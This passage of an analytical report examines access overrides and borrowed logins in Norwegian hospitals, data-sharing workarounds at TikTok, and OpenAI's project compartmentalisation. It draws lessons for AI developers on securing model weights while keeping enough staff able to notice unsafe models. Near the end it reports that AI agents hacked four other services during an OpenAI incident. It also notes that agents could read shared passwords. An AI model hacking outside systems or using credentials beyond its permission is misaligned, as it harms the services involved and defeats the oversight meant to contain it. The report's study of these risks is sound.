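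Overrides on this scale are very hard to review. Staff at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, opened records more than a million times in October 2010, and a study there found that self-authorisation accounted for about 15% of opened documents. If the same share applied to record views, reviewers would have had about 150,000 overrides to check that month. At an illustrative two minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for about 31 people. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* also found that a complete audit would be unfeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few percent would be very laborious. The recorded reasons are a poor guide to which overrides deserve attention, because according to Hystad, a third of the staff who overrode most often did not choose their reason deliberately.

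Software can reduce the number of accesses that people have to review. In a pilot at Oslo's hospitals, a program scored 7.3 million record views by how far they departed from normal patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. A US hospital system mentioned in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) logged more than 4 million accesses in one week. The paper proposes having software work out why each access probably happened, so that people examine only those it can't explain.

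For *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, auditors from Norway's Office of the Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) watched staff use electronic patient record systems in 16 departments of four large hospital trusts in the spring of 2014. Staff at two of the trusts had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords. When someone overrode the access rules, the software accepted any word, or even a single character, as the reason. None of the trusts searched its logs systematically for misuse, so the auditors thought it was almost a matter of chance whether a trust would discover staff snooping.

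The auditors also found that some staff were unaware of access they could use, which could delay an urgent response. In one Oslo department, neither a nurse nor the two managers above her knew that she could authorise herself to open a record. Other staff in the same trusts had kept permissions they no longer needed.

The evidence covers only 16 departments, and the finding about borrowed logins depends on what staff told state auditors. Some may not have mentioned borrowing logins, so the practice could have been more common than the audit suggests.

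Stricter log review could also discourage staff from reading information they need. In one survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once left information unread that they should have read, because the log would show they had opened it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of logging had stopped them from reading something they needed professionally. Both figures are self-reported, and nobody checked whether patients were harmed, but they support the earlier concern that fear of an audit may deter responders.

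Better-fitting permissions should reduce the need for overrides, but staff may still want them. Norwegian hospitals have been moving to a system that grants access when someone records a decision about a patient's treatment, such as to hold a check-up a year after surgery. A simulation predicted that this would save clinicians considerable time. But the clinicians and system administrators Hystad surveyed about the new approach still considered extensive overrides necessary for patient safety.

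### Borrowed logins

An access log records a borrowed login under the account owner's name, so researchers have to talk to staff or watch them work to detect it. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and consulted 19 security experts, IT managers and IT staff. They concluded that workarounds were the norm, and that staff often taught them to newcomers as correct practice. People shared passwords, wrote them down, and left sessions open for the next colleague as a courtesy.

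Medical staff who worked around access limits mostly had practical reasons. One doctor used a dictation system that logged him out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he lost almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day this way. Trainee doctors changed departments every 30 days, and colleagues then consulted them about former patients whose records the trainees could no longer open.

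Workarounds also caused harm. Doctors ordered drugs for the wrong patient because someone had left another patient's record open on the screen. A technician used a doctor's code to create fake reports.

Koppel and colleagues did not measure how often staff used these workarounds or how much treatment time they saved. They also collected stories from medical discussion lists, where people are more likely to post striking cases than ordinary ones. "The norm" is therefore their judgement, although the borrowed logins in Norway make it more credible.

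### What carries over to AI operations

Like hospital staff, an on-call engineer whose model is giving dangerous answers has a reason to use whatever login works. Engineers hand incidents over at the end of a shift, as nurses do, and may find it convenient to hand over an open session too. Engineers who change projects still get questions about the old one, and may need their old access to answer them. Hospital staff found workarounds when permissions fitted this kind of work badly, and an AI developer that makes the same mistake should expect some too.

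Borrowed logins would also make an incident harder to diagnose. If an unexplained command appears under the name of an engineer who was asleep, responders may spend an hour investigating a suspected account theft before a colleague admits to using the login. A password that staff keep in a shared file may be available to any AI agent that can read the file. The hospital studies covered only people, so they don't show how much access by AI agents adds to the danger.

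Refusing access usually does less harm on an AI compute system than in a hospital. In her doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad argues that the availability of information takes precedence over privacy in a medical crisis. Hospitals therefore allow access when in doubt, while most other safety-critical systems deny it. A stalled training run costs money, but nobody dies while an engineer waits for approval. Developers therefore have less reason than hospitals to let everyone override the rules, especially where the override would let someone copy the weights.

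A small partition is also much easier to audit than a hospital. If 50 people each override the rules twice a week and each review takes five minutes, checking every override takes a little over eight hours a week. Stronger login methods might reduce borrowing, but the Norwegian audit provides little evidence for this. The auditors reported no borrowing at St. Olavs Hospital, which required a personal card as well as a password, but they also reported none at the University Hospital of North Norway, where staff didn't need a card.

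### TikTok's separated US operation

Press reports about TikTok describe managers, not only individual employees, relaxing a restriction that hindered work. US regulators feared that China's government could obtain Americans' data through TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance. TikTok responded with Project Texas, a plan to store this data in the United States under a separate US team's control. According to BuzzFeed News' *Inside Project Texas, TikTok’s Big Answer To US Lawmakers’ China Fears*, which drew on seven current and former employees, thousands of staff worked on the move. The US team still reported to executives in China at the time. Fortune (2024) puts the project's cost at $1.5 billion.

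The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2024 that data was still leaving Project Texas, TikTok's separated operation. According to the summary in Washington Examiner's *Chinese parent company still accessing US TikTok user data and tweaking algorithm*, staff could at first share data outside Project Texas only in aggregated form, and only if TikTok's app needed it. They couldn't save it on their own computers, which made it hard to keep up with demand. The rules loosened informally in the spring of 2023, and one employee said the protections had become a "wink and a nod". Social Media Today quotes the *Journal* as saying managers sometimes told workers to share data with colleagues elsewhere in the company. Some of that data identified individual users, according to IAPP's *TikTok employees claim company still shares Americans' data* (2024).

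TikTok's spokesperson replied that Oracle, the US company that hosts the data, had full access to TikTok's source code and algorithm.

In a related case in July 2024, US government lawyers alleged in court that TikTok employees had sent sensitive data about US users through Lark, the company's internal messaging system, and that some of the data ended up on Chinese servers (Fortune, 2024). This is one side's account, because the government was TikTok's opponent in the case. Some of the sharing may also have happened before there was a barrier to work around. A spokesperson had told Fortune (2024) that the secure environment for a US-only version of Lark was ready in January 2023, but that the company was still isolating the data within it more than a year later.

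None of these reports concerns an outage, and none estimates how much time the sharing saved. They do suggest that staff inside a partition are likely to get around it if they depend on colleagues outside and have no approved way to send those colleagues what they need. An AI developer could, for example, set up a reviewed route for sending out error logs before an incident, so that staff don't have to improvise one during it.

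### OpenAI's closed projects

In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. The article relied on unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says the effort began in 2024 and accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

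The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes "information tenting", an OpenAI practice that let employees work only on projects they were specifically cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, only cleared staff could discuss the project in shared office space. Some found the limits almost impossible to work with, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which quotes one person's complaint to the *Financial Times*: "You either had everything or nothing." It adds that OpenAI has since refined the approach. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that tenting slowed collaboration, but gives no source.

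These articles all draw on the same *Financial Times* report, so they count as one account. Their only quote about employees' experience comes from one person. They describe frustration but do not report that anyone evaded the rules.

The complaint does identify a specific fault in the permissions. If clearance covers either a whole project or none of it, an infrastructure engineer who needs to find out why one job has stalled must be given access to the whole project or stay out. The company then either exposes more secrets than the repair requires or loses her help. Narrower permissions, such as access to a job's error messages but not its purpose or results, would reduce both problems.

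### Secrecy and the people who would notice a problem

Confining a project to a few people may also exclude those who would notice that its model is unsafe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a leading proponent of this argument, writes in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secret training would increase the risks of losing control of AGI and of a few people gaining too much power. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The safety argument depends on who sees the evidence, because a researcher who has never heard of a model can't question its test results, and the few who can may share the same assumptions.

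He also doubts that secrecy would keep out the most capable spies. He expects China's government to find out about such a project anyway, and points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from foreign spies. If he is right, secrecy would hinder overseers more than adversaries. But a spy who learns that a model exists still has to steal it, and short access lists can make that harder.

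Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, predicts in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that developers will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, which makes internal use a key source of risk. During that period, customers and independent researchers can't report faults in the model, so the developer depends on its own staff to notice them. Compartmentalisation reduces the number of staff who can.

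Security specialists reply that each additional person with access creates another chance for theft or sabotage, and RAND gives the same reason for keeping access lists short. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) applies this argument to people who have access only for emergencies. It argues that their permanent privileges often contribute to the incidents they are supposed to fix, and cites a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker used a highly privileged account. It recommends emergency accounts that have no permissions until several people approve a request. It supports this proposal with examples but does not compare breach rates. Requiring several approvers would also bring back the night-time delays that emergency access is meant to avoid.

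A simple calculation with illustrative inputs shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose each person on a project has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a theft, whether deliberately or through a stolen account. Each also has a 5% chance of noticing an obvious safety fault and a 0.5% chance of noticing a subtle one. If people act independently, the earlier formula for reaching someone on an access list gives the results below.

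| People on the project | Theft within a year | Someone notices an obvious fault | Someone notices a subtle fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 64% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 22% |
| 200 | 18% | Over 99% | 63% |

Expanding the project from 50 people to 200 raises the risk of theft by 13 percentage points. It raises the chance of noticing an obvious fault by about 8 points, and a subtle one by 41. The case for openness is therefore stronger if the dangerous faults are expected to be subtle, though it also depends on how much worse an unnoticed fault would be than a theft. Assuming that people notice faults independently overstates the chance of detection, because people on the same team tend to have the same blind spots. A few reviewers from other teams might improve detection more than 150 extra project members would.

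The theft column also rests on the assumption that everyone who knows about the project could expose its weights. A developer can let a safety researcher read test results and incident reports without letting her copy a checkpoint. Apollo Research accepts this distinction in its own work. Its security policy limits sensitive information to as few people as practical, because a leak of a developer's secrets could cause serious harm. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies publish specific information about a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, which outsiders could read without a login.

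OpenAI's July 2026 incident is weaker support for Kokotajlo's argument than it may appear, because some staff saw warning signs weeks before the break-in and it still happened. Outside evidence from Hugging Face did help. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services but does not name them, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether the services' owners noticed anything.

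TikTok is a better example of insiders revealing a problem. The public learned that the data rules had loosened because employees who could see the change told reporters. If the company had confined that knowledge to a few loyal managers, the story might never have come out. But regulators had objected to that same wide circulation inside the company.

At the Norwegian hospitals, thousands of people could open the records but hardly anyone checked who did, which shows that broad access doesn't guarantee oversight. This supports the security specialists' concern about misuse, although the hospital case involved privacy rather than stolen model weights.

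Neither side has measured how a project's size affects its safety. A developer could start by recording, for each safety problem, who noticed it first, whether that person was on the project's access list, and how long the warning took to reach someone who could act. If people outside the project had found many of the problems, the developer would have a reason to let more of them see its test results.
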